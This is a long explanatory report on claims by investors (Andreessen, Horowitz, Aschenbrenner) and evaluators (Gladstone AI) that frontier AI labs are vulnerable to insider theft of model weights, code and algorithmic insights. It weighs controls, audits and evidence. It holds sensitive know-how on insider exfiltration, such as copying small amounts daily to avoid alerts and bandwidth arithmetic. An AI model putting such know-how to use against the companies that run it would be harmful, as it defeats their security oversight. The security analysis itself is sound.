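# Investor and evaluator pressure on AI companies over cybersecurity, and the risk of theft by foreign-national insiders

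## What an AI company has to lose, and what ordinary security controls do

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Their main assets are digital files and the knowledge of their staff, and a person can copy either without taking anything away from the owner. Some investors, and some of the outside evaluators that assess these companies' safety and security, say the companies guard their technology poorly and that an employee, especially one under pressure from a foreign government, could easily take it. Such an employee is an insider, a term that covers anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems or premises, including contractors and cleaners.

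### Weights, code and insights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, treats them as the asset that combines all the expensive inputs to a model, including chips, data and training methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, to run the model. RAND put the computing cost of inference, which means running a finished model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Many staff need to know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's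 restrictions or monitoring.

The weights of a frontier model already ran to terabytes in 2024, which makes them harder to steal. Even so, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was irreversibly leaked. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Source code consists of the programs that prepare the data, run the training and serve the finished model to customers. It is far smaller than the weights, and engineers need to read it to do their jobs. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto compared it with chip designs. He said a thief who steals chip designs still has to build the hardware, but one who steals code can use it "pretty rapidly". That is true only if the thief already owns a data center to run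 it on.

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models, held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable insights are also the smallest. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

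A thief who steals an insight still has to build a model that uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. That would have required computing power, data and skilled engineers; a rival without them could only have sold the idea to someone better equipped. The Chinese company DeepSeek's spending shows how much hardware still matters. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of a model that competed with leading US ones, but that figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

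The same training recipe often exists in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so locking only the code repository leaves the other two copies unprotected. A rival can also copy a stronger model's abilities without stealing any files, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, and controls on staff do not prevent this. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes this method, called adversarial distillation.

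### Four kinds of insider

Careless employees mean no harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates negligence (letting a stranger follow through a secure door) from accident (mistyping an email address). Employees also commonly break rules for convenience. SpyCloud (2026), a security vendor summarizing figures that Verizon collected across many industries, lists convenience as the motive in 60% of insider misuse and money in 33%. Its example of convenience is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home.

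Employees who leave for a rival may take work with them. Researchers at CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University, found two patterns in the thefts they collected, according to an extract from their guide on InformIT. The "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new employer or a side business. The "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders for some larger purpose. The cases split about evenly between the two.

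An employee who sells secrets stays in the job and hands material to whoever pays. The buyer may be a competitor, a criminal group or a government working through a middleman, and the employee may never learn which.

A state-directed insider acts for a government that has planted, recruited, paid or coerced them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an intelligence service can train its own people to be strong candidates before they apply. They write that extortion often begins when a handler talks an employee into a minor favor. The handler then tells the employee that the favor was a serious and possibly illegal breach, and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating.

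Nobody has measured how common each kind is at AI companies. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 3% of breaches to privilege misuse, its category for people who abuse access they legitimately hold, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect growth in other categories, since the share of system intrusions rose from 36% to 61% over the same reports. The figures also include only detected breaches, so they would miss a well-run spy inside a laboratory. The 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025 ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as the top threat to algorithmic insights, though they based this on judgment rather than a count of incidents.

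The four kinds differ in motive, which a company rarely knows at the time. An engineer who downloads a code repository the week before resigning could belong to any of them, and the download would look the same in the records whatever the motive.

A "foreign national" is a person who is not a citizen of the country where they work, though US export law narrows the term by treating permanent residents like citizens. The term describes legal status, not conduct. CISA defines an insider by access and knowledge, regardless of nationality. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the recruited spies whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, were American citizens working for the US government. Montes acted from ideology and Hanssen for money. Nationality may matter for one route, coercion, because a government can more easily threaten someone whose family lives within its reach. But citizens can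 also have family abroad, and people disagree about how much weight nationality should have in decisions about access.

### The controls, in the order a thief meets them

To steal, an insider has to get hired, log in, reach the material, copy it, move it out and, usually, leave. Each standard control interrupts one of these steps.

Before hiring someone, an employer can run a background check to verify the candidate's identity and work history and look for criminal records or other warning signs. This can stop an impostor with a weak story, but it is much less effective against a candidate whom an intelligence service has prepared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such people remain hard to detect even at the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which rate protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. A check at hiring also cannot detect whether an employee will later take a bribe.

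Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key or a code on a phone, which stops one person from logging in as another. An insider can still log in to their own account, but the login links what they do afterward to their name.

Companies use access management to decide who can use a system or enter a room, and to remove that access when it is no longer needed. The basic rule is least privilege, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as limiting each user to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The rule can greatly restrict access to model weights. RAND points out that most work on a model does not require reading the whole file, so staff can use the model through an interface that resists copying. Code is harder to restrict, and AI companies' use of coding assistants adds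 to the difficulty. An assistant with access to the full codebase can reproduce restricted code for an engineer who isn't allowed to open it, so the assistant's access needs limits too.

Unlike least privilege, which limits what one person can reach, compartmentalization divides the information itself so that no one outside a small group sees all of it. A recruited engineer outside that group can then hand over only one part of a training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights. It hampers research, because researchers make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts in their study largely agreed about this drawback but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

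Two-person approval requires a second authorized person to consent to a sensitive action, such as exporting a set of weights. A lone thief then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The control is weaker against CERT's "ambitious leader" pattern, in which the thief recruits colleagues.

Logging records who opened, changed or copied which file, and when. Logs don't prevent copying, but they provide evidence afterwards and may deter people who know about them. They can also help a company spot theft while there is still time to act. Software can compare each account's activity with its usual pattern and flag departures for an analyst to investigate, such as a jump in downloads or a first visit to an unfamiliar repository. An insider who copies a little every day may never trigger an alert. The response can also be slow. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports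 that research cited in CISA's September 2026 guide put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. At that pace, someone who copies files during a two-week notice period would leave the company long before the incident was contained.

Data-loss prevention software inspects email, uploads and other outgoing channels, and blocks or holds files it recognizes as sensitive. It misses sensitive files it doesn't recognize, and it can't stop someone from photographing a screen. Other controls restrict the volume, speed or destinations of outgoing data, whatever its content. A ban on USB drives is the physical equivalent. These limits protect model weights well because the files are so large. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave. The limits do little to protect a page describing a new training method, which would take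 a fraction of a second to send.

Removing a departing employee's access means closing their accounts, canceling their badge and collecting their equipment, ideally before they leave the building. CISA's guide also advises against letting dismissed employees back in without an escort. These steps prevent someone from returning with old credentials, but they don't protect files already copied or methods remembered. For those, a company has confidentiality agreements, exit interviews and, in the end, the courts. RAND's experts rated former employees as one of the few routes that even an amateur attacker could use to obtain a company's insights.

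Most of these measures are cheap for an AI company. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that developers should begin by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it. He added that some of the start-ups he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

### What a certificate proves

Companies usually show customers and investors that they have such controls by pointing to one of a few common standards.

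NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalog of safeguards written for US federal systems that companies may also use voluntarily. It covers access control, audit records, personnel security and physical protection, among other fields. An organization selects safeguards from the catalog and adapts them. The entries that the Aerospace Corporation lists include dual authorization, monitoring accounts for atypical use, and disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, so the main defenses against insiders have been documented for years.

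ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and check the results. An outside body audits the company and issues a certificate. The company decides which parts of the business the certificate covers.

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American accountancy profession. It always covers security, and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated over a period of months.

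All of this is worth having, since a company that cannot list who has access to its weights cannot limit that access. But an auditor mostly checks that the company follows its own procedures, such as whether a manager reviewed the access list each quarter or whether the accounts in a sample of departures were closed on time. A researcher whose job requires access to the weights belongs on that list, and could copy them while the company is following every procedure. NIST distinguishes the strength of a safeguard from the confidence anyone can have in it, and a clean audit mainly provides confidence that a process exists. Even that confidence can be misplaced outside the audit's scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a security policy that a company adopted but never implemented as one route of attack.

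Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop. A more direct test would give a trusted tester an ordinary researcher's account and see whether they could get a file out of the company. Testing by simulated attack is established practice. Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told Congress that it is one of the foundations of AI security, along with access controls and continuous monitoring. A SOC 2 auditor may ask for proof that such a test took place, but a company can get a clean report even if the simulated attack succeeded.

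## The investors' charge: Andreessen, Horowitz and Aschenbrenner

Three investors have made the best-known accusations that frontier AI companies can't keep their secrets. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who started a hedge fund, is the only one of the three who had worked at an AI company, as a researcher at OpenAI. None of them has published the result of a simulated attack on an AI company.

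### Andreessen's post of March 2024

Andreessen made his accusation during an argument about whether companies should give their AI models away. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just sued the company, partly because it had stopped publishing its work. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended it on X. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source, which in AI means letting anyone download a model or its code. Khosla then asked whether Andreessen would also open-source the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

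On March 3 Andreessen took up the comparison "for discussion". If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, and the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, then OpenAI would need strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", where a spy could bribe the cleaning crew to stick USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption" was that China had fully penetrated all such American labs and was downloading all their research and code each night. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, he concluded that the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately.

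Andreessen didn't mean it. In a follow-up post he wrote that "of course every part of this is absurd", that AI is math and not nukes, and that governments should not nationalize AI companies. Hetzner reported his clarification that he opposed government intervention and wanted to expose the folly of OpenAI's turn toward secrecy. He took Khosla's premise that AI is like the bomb, followed it to a conclusion that few people in Silicon Valley would accept, and expected his readers to give up the premise.

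Bad security is a step in that argument, because nobody would have a reason to nationalize a lab that already met the Manhattan Project's standard. But a reader who gives up the premise has no reason to want the armed guards, and Andreessen, who was arguing for open models, didn't propose a milder control in their place. It is unclear whether "every part" also covered the swiss cheese. His first explanations were about nuclear weapons, the freedom to do research and nationalization, and he didn't withdraw the assumption about nightly downloads in any of them.

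Others accepted the security claim. Musk replied that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". Khosla still disagreed about open models, but wrote that the government should both provide and require cyber protection for the most advanced AI. OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment from Confino or Hetzner.

Everyone in this exchange had a financial stake or a grievance. Khosla's firm owned part of OpenAI and would gain if the company could keep its methods secret. Musk was suing OpenAI and had founded a competitor, xAI. Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, then the leading American company giving away model weights. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, manages over $90 billion, according to StationLM's *The Twenty Minute VC (20VC)*, a set of podcast notes. The firm had led an investment in the French open-model company Mistral in December 2023. But TechCrunch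 had named it among the buyers of OpenAI shares in April 2023, so Andreessen was criticizing a company in which his own firm had reportedly invested.

### Horowitz and the claim about Chinese nationals

A harsher version of the charge appears under Horowitz's name. In April 2026 his firm reposted a podcast episode from November 2025 and included a summary on the page, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). According to the summary, "keeping secrets was always a delusion" at Google and OpenAI, because so many of their employees are Chinese citizens. The writer blames the Biden administration for backing closed models anyway, and so keeping American work closed while Chinese open models spread.

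The summary's writer chose those words and did not present them as a quotation. The episode came from a talk Horowitz gave at Columbia University. In Columbia Business School's published account of the talk, he dismisses secrecy as a way to protect the American lead but does not mention Chinese nationals. He spoke of them more warmly to Fortune (2025) in October of that year. He called the relationship with China his hardest current problem and said that many Chinese nationals in the US "are helping our companies".

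According to Columbia, he argues that even the Manhattan Project had spies, and that information now travels instantly and rival governments are good at surveillance, so clamping down on research would mostly slow Americans down. He reportedly concludes that the US should do what an open society does well and give everybody a shot at the technology. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's nationality.

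The summary's version adds the inference that a company employing many Chinese nationals has no secrets. Supporting that inference would require knowing how many of those employees a government had approached and how many had agreed to help, and the summary has no figures on either. Fortune's quotation suggests that losing these employees would also hurt American companies, which want their work.

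Horowitz's own version has a different weakness. It treats a secret as either kept or lost, but a secret that leaks after two years still gives its holder two years of advantage, which publishing would give up on the first day. His historical example supports both sides. Soviet spies did get into the Manhattan Project. But the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite, a candidate material for a reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement of their own, had no published figure to correct it, and turned to heavy water, which helped doom their program. Aschenbrenner tells that story, from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, to argue for more secrecy.

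Horowitz's firm also has an interest here, because it invests in start-ups, and many start-ups save money by building on models that someone else gives away. Horowitz defends open models again in a July podcast, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), this time as critical for security as well as for competition.

### Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner had better grounds for an opinion because he had worked at OpenAI. He joined in 2023 to work on superalignment, the company's name for research on keeping AI systems under control once they are more capable than people. In June 2024 he described what followed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

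Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and most of them told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. By his account, the person who delivered it told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

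Nobody has publicly confirmed that last remark, and neither he nor OpenAI has published the memo. Its wording matters because the description might be fair if the memo cast suspicion on colleagues for where they were born, but hardly if it was about the methods of Chinese intelligence.

In July 2024, a month after the interview, Cade Metz of the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

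This intrusion came from outside, so it isn't evidence about disloyal staff. It fits the view that insights leak more easily than weights, since the thief got people's conversations about the technology but none of the large files. Compartmentalization would have reduced what the thief could learn from any one forum.

The two accounts of the timing don't match. Metz linked the memo to this breach, and an OpenAI spokesperson told him the company had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner described an incident while he was an employee, weeks after he wrote his memo. He may have meant a second incident that never became public, or one side may have the dates wrong.

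OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 and told its employees that he had leaked information. He told Patel that the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think the date was sensitive because OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

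OpenAI also complained that Aschenbrenner had been unforthcoming about whom he had sent the document to, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. A lawyer had also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him again, but the company's spokesperson told Metz that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Transformer covered his side in June 2024 in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, to which OpenAI did not respond.

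The two versions differ less than they seem to. On Aschenbrenner's telling, the formal charge concerned the document, and the old warning made the penalty harsher. A company could describe the same decision as a dismissal for leaking. Patel put to him the best defense of OpenAI, that he had gone outside the chain of command. Patel also saw the problem with that defense, since a board exists to oversee the managers and can't do so if employees aren't allowed to tell it about weak security.

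Aschenbrenner's account is slight evidence that OpenAI had some controls. He said the company went through all his digital files and found the document, which was more than six months old and had been shared openly from his work account. So OpenAI kept records that let it trace who had sent what to whom. But it seems to have checked them only after it began to suspect him, and a spy who had sent the same file to a foreign government would have had those six months to send more.

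### The essay and the hedge fund

On the day of the interview, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In its security section, he wrote that the leading labs were handing the key secrets of AGI to China "on a silver platter".

Aschenbrenner put the algorithmic secrets first. He argued that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't help China much without the recipe behind it, but that the methods companies were developing in 2024 would go into every later model. He estimated that better algorithms make computing power go about three times further each year. At that rate, two years of progress are worth a roughly tenfold larger computing cluster and four years a hundredfold larger one, so he claimed the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar rate. They estimate that the computing power needed for a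 given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how far behind Chinese companies would be without the theft. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead. If a Chinese company trails by only eight months, stealing all the secrets would help it about as much as doubling its computing power, which is still valuable but far less than a hundredfold increase.

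Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or compartmentalization, and that staff kept material on easily hacked online services and talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He thought this was fixable, because perhaps only dozens of people at each lab needed the details of a given breakthrough, and because quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Adopting those firms' ordinary practices would help a great deal against normal commercial espionage, he wrote. Against an all-out effort by China he wanted much more, including data centers cut off from outside networks, security clearances for researchers and regular penetration tests by the National Security Agency.

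He also quoted Andreessen's swiss cheese passage at length but left out the follow-up, in which Andreessen called every part of it absurd. Readers of the essay would take the passage as independent support from a well-informed investor.

By then Aschenbrenner was already raising money for an investment firm. It opened in 2024 with about $225 million from the founders of Stripe, Jane Street and others, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, put the firm at $1.5 billion in October 2025, and by the start of July 2026 it had reportedly reached as much as $45 billion. The firm had borrowed heavily to bet on the suppliers of AI data centers. When those shares fell that month, it had to sell all its public stocks to the investment firm Citadel, but it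 kept a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion. The Next Web also reports that Aschenbrenner is engaged to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive.

These interests are a reason for caution about his forecasts of an AI boom, from which his fund stood to profit directly. They are less relevant to the memo, which he wrote in 2023, before the fund existed, while working for the company he was criticizing. When he left, he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an agreement that he thought would limit what he could say.

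### Is theft easy?

The critics make three separate claims: that an insider could easily steal from an AI company, that China has already stolen from one, and that China does so every night and takes everything. Evidence that theft would be easy does not show that China is taking everything every night.

Andreessen called his claim an assumption and cited nothing he had seen. His scenario of a bribed cleaner is still worth taking seriously, because cleaners are insiders who spend time alone near computers. A USB device might record an employee's passwords or install software on an unprotected laptop, but it would do much less on a locked, encrypted machine with its ports disabled. Model weights would be harder to steal, since companies keep them in data centers. If outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte per second, a thief could move about 29 gigabytes in an eight-hour night. That would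 cover a great deal of code and nearly every research memo a company owns, but it is less than 3% of one terabyte, and the largest models' weights take up several terabytes. Theft of the "research and code" Andreessen described is therefore more plausible than theft of weights, which he did not mention.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that stealing the algorithms would be "all extremely easy". He could draw on about a year of working at OpenAI, but for Google he relied on documents. He said Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. US prosecutors had also charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying source code into the Apple Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, so he inferred that the others would be even easier to steal from.

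The Ding example supports the first claim well. Ding had ordinary access and no special skill, yet he got files past the monitoring of a very large technology company. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case doesn't support the idea that China can read a lab's files at will, since it concerns one man's copying, and investigators caught him. Aschenbrenner answers that the case was "probably just the tip of the iceberg", and that Ding got caught only because he did other foolish things. That may be true, but evidence about caught thieves can't settle it.

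A company could provide better evidence that theft is easy by publishing the results of a simulated attack, including one that starts with a cleaner's badge. Investigators could show that theft has happened by finding a company's files on a foreign server, or a former employee of a Chinese lab could describe using them. A company could also plant a harmless, distinctive error in its internal code and see whether a competitor's system reproduces it. Disproving the claim of total penetration would be much harder, because no one could distinguish a theft that left no trace from no theft at all.

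OpenAI has answered only in general terms that outsiders can't check. Its spokesperson told Metz that the company disagreed with Aschenbrenner's characterization of its security, and Matt Knight, its head of security at the time, said it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Still, Aschenbrenner's testimony is only one former employee's view of one company in 2023 and early 2024. Others have reported similar problems, notably in Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews.

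### How Chinese companies could catch up without a thief

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the US would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and wrote that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China has stayed competitive since then. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and in January 2025 China's DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), it matched the best models and anyone could download its weights.

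Theft would explain this, but so would several other things. The best documented is distillation, in which a company copies a competitor's model by opening accounts, sending it a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. No insider is involved, so any evidence would be in the competitor's customer records, as clusters of accounts that sent unusually systematic questions.

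The US government alleges this about Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in breach of its terms of service, according to *7/22*, from the newsletter MTS Live. He also said that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips in violation of US export controls. US agencies published their own description of distillation in September.

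If the accusation is right, it is evidence against Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads, because a company that held the weights of Claude Fable 5 could run the model and would not need to collect its answers through customer accounts. But an intelligence service might steal weights and keep them from commercial companies. Distillation also copies a model's behavior without revealing how its developer trained it, so a company might distill one model while using a training recipe stolen from somewhere else. A stolen recipe leaves no obvious mark on the finished product, so the theft that Aschenbrenner worried about most is also the hardest to rule out.

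Knowledge also leaves AI companies lawfully. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that they published nearly everything until a couple of years before his essay, and he told Patel that China had some good language models because it was using open code such as Meta's Llama. Methods also spread through gossip, hiring and blog posts. Schneider and Hauser (2024) discussed in a podcast episode how the "secret sauce" of the top labs ends up in newsletters. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. An engineer who accepts such an offer brings years of experience, most of which is legal to use.

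Chinese engineers also invent things themselves. When R1 came out, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Sputnik shocked Americans because a rival had launched the first satellite. The comparison fits poorly with Andreessen's assumption ten months earlier that China was copying all American AI research every night.

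Theft may still be common, but a strong Chinese model is poor evidence of it, because such models would appear with or without theft.

### Why invest in a company whose secrets are gone?

Buying shares in OpenAI looks strange if Andreessen believed his own assumption. Aschenbrenner's position is similar. He said American labs were leaking their most valuable knowledge, and he now has billions of dollars invested in one of them.

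Investors can have good reasons to back an AI company despite the risk of theft. Customers pay the company to run a model for them reliably, which takes data centers, sales staff and a reputation that satisfies a bank's lawyers. A Chinese ministry with a stolen copy has none of these in the American market. The stolen copy also becomes outdated, while investors are mostly paying for the models that the company will build over the next several years. Stealing the current code doesn't give the thief the staff who will develop those models.

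Investors may also tolerate weak security because the harm from a theft may fall on other people. If a foreign military uses a stolen model, the damage is to national security, and the developer loses little money. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a security measure that slows research by 10% can make a company fall behind its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. On that reasoning, an investor can believe that security is terrible and still prefer that the company spend its money on something else. Companies do, however, owe shareholders some warning about such risks.

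Free models from abroad threaten the investment more directly than espionage does. When the US government threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies signed an open letter asking it not to block access to Chinese open models, according to MTS Live. Cheap models from any country help most of the start-ups that a firm like a16z has invested in, but hurt the few that sell expensive ones.

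Andreessen may not have fully believed what he wrote. He wrote it to win an argument about open source, then called the argument absurd. His firm's reported purchase of OpenAI shares is probably better evidence of what he thought the company's secrets were worth.

### Could better security speed up a race?

Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting secrecy is safety. He argued that if the US is one or two years ahead, it can pause for six months at the most dangerous stage to make sure its systems are under control. If theft cut that lead to one or two months, each side would have to rush, which would make the race more reckless.

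The opposing argument is about how China would see the protective measures. A government that moves AI research behind fences and clears the staff for secret work appears to be building a weapon, and its rivals may respond by speeding up or by sabotage. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a version of this case with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warned that treating the contest like the Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, still calls for keeping the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

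Good security also gives AI companies more reason to race, because it makes a lead more valuable. A company that expects others to copy whatever it builds has less reason to spend billions on building it first.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the leader does with its lead. Aschenbrenner's argument has a gap here. He says competition among American companies is so fierce that none will accept a 10% slowdown for security, but that competition would also put pressure on them not to use a lead over China to proceed more cautiously. His answer is a government project that could impose a pause on all of them, but Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks thought such a project would provoke China.

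This objection applies to the fortified data centers and security clearances. It is a weak argument against least privilege, prompt removal of old accounts or a ban on USB drives. Banks and trading firms already do these things, and no foreign government would see them as preparations for war.

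## The evaluators' charge: Gladstone AI, public ratings and resident assessors

Gladstone AI, a small American firm that advises federal agencies, has collected complaints like Aschenbrenner's from people at several companies. Other evaluators publish ratings of the companies, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these evaluators work inside the two companies.

### Gladstone AI's interviews

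The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI in 2021. A year later, the US State Department commissioned the four-person firm to report on the risks of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm consulted more than 200 people. Claims Journal (2024) lists US, UK and Canadian government officials, major cloud providers, safety organizations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier AI companies. The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024), proposed interim safeguards, export controls on the AI supply chain and eventually a new US regulatory agency. A notice at the front says the views are the authors' and not the department's.

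The brothers gave examples of poor security to The Washington Times (2024) that June. Jeremie Harris described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. The firm had also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The newspaper linked those experiments to a separate fear, that the experimenters might lose control of an AI system. In a café, a stranger could read the screen or steal the laptop and any code or memos on it, though the weights of a frontier model are unlikely to be there. Disk encryption and a rule that code stays on company servers would remove most of that risk.

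Edouard Harris told the newspaper that a security official at one lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. That was poor reasoning, because an intelligence service that steals a model doesn't need to enter it on a public leaderboard. But the story is also weak evidence about the lab. Harris had heard from an insider about a conversation between the official and an AI worker, so the remark passed through at least two people before it reached a reporter. The brothers wouldn't name the lab, to protect their sources.

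In April 2025 they published *America's Superintelligence Project*, on how the US government might secure a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers, data center executives, and researchers and executives at the top labs. The report neither supports nor opposes such a project, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. It says that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and that a competent adversary could easily obtain sensitive technology. It also acknowledges that most US labs had improved their security somewhat since the 2024 plan.

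### What anonymous witnesses can establish

The most serious allegation in the 2025 report is that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The Harrises attribute it to lab insiders they spoke to between 2022 and early 2024, but don't explain how those insiders knew. An employee can see firsthand that colleagues work in cafés, or that an executive rejected a request for better security. To know that a government had taken the weights, they would need evidence such as records of a large unexplained transfer or a briefing from investigators.

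Several of the quotations are openly guesses. One researcher described a running joke at work that their employer was China's top AI lab, since China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had probably penetrated it and didn't care, because they expected no more than a light penalty from the government. He added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, talked about how compromised one lab "might be".

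According to a footnote, later events justified the insiders' concerns. The examples include phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and Chinese hackers' theft of a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. These incidents are good evidence that Chinese thieves and spies want American technology and sometimes get it. None of them was a theft of weights from a frontier AI company, but the lack of a public case doesn't prove the insiders wrong.

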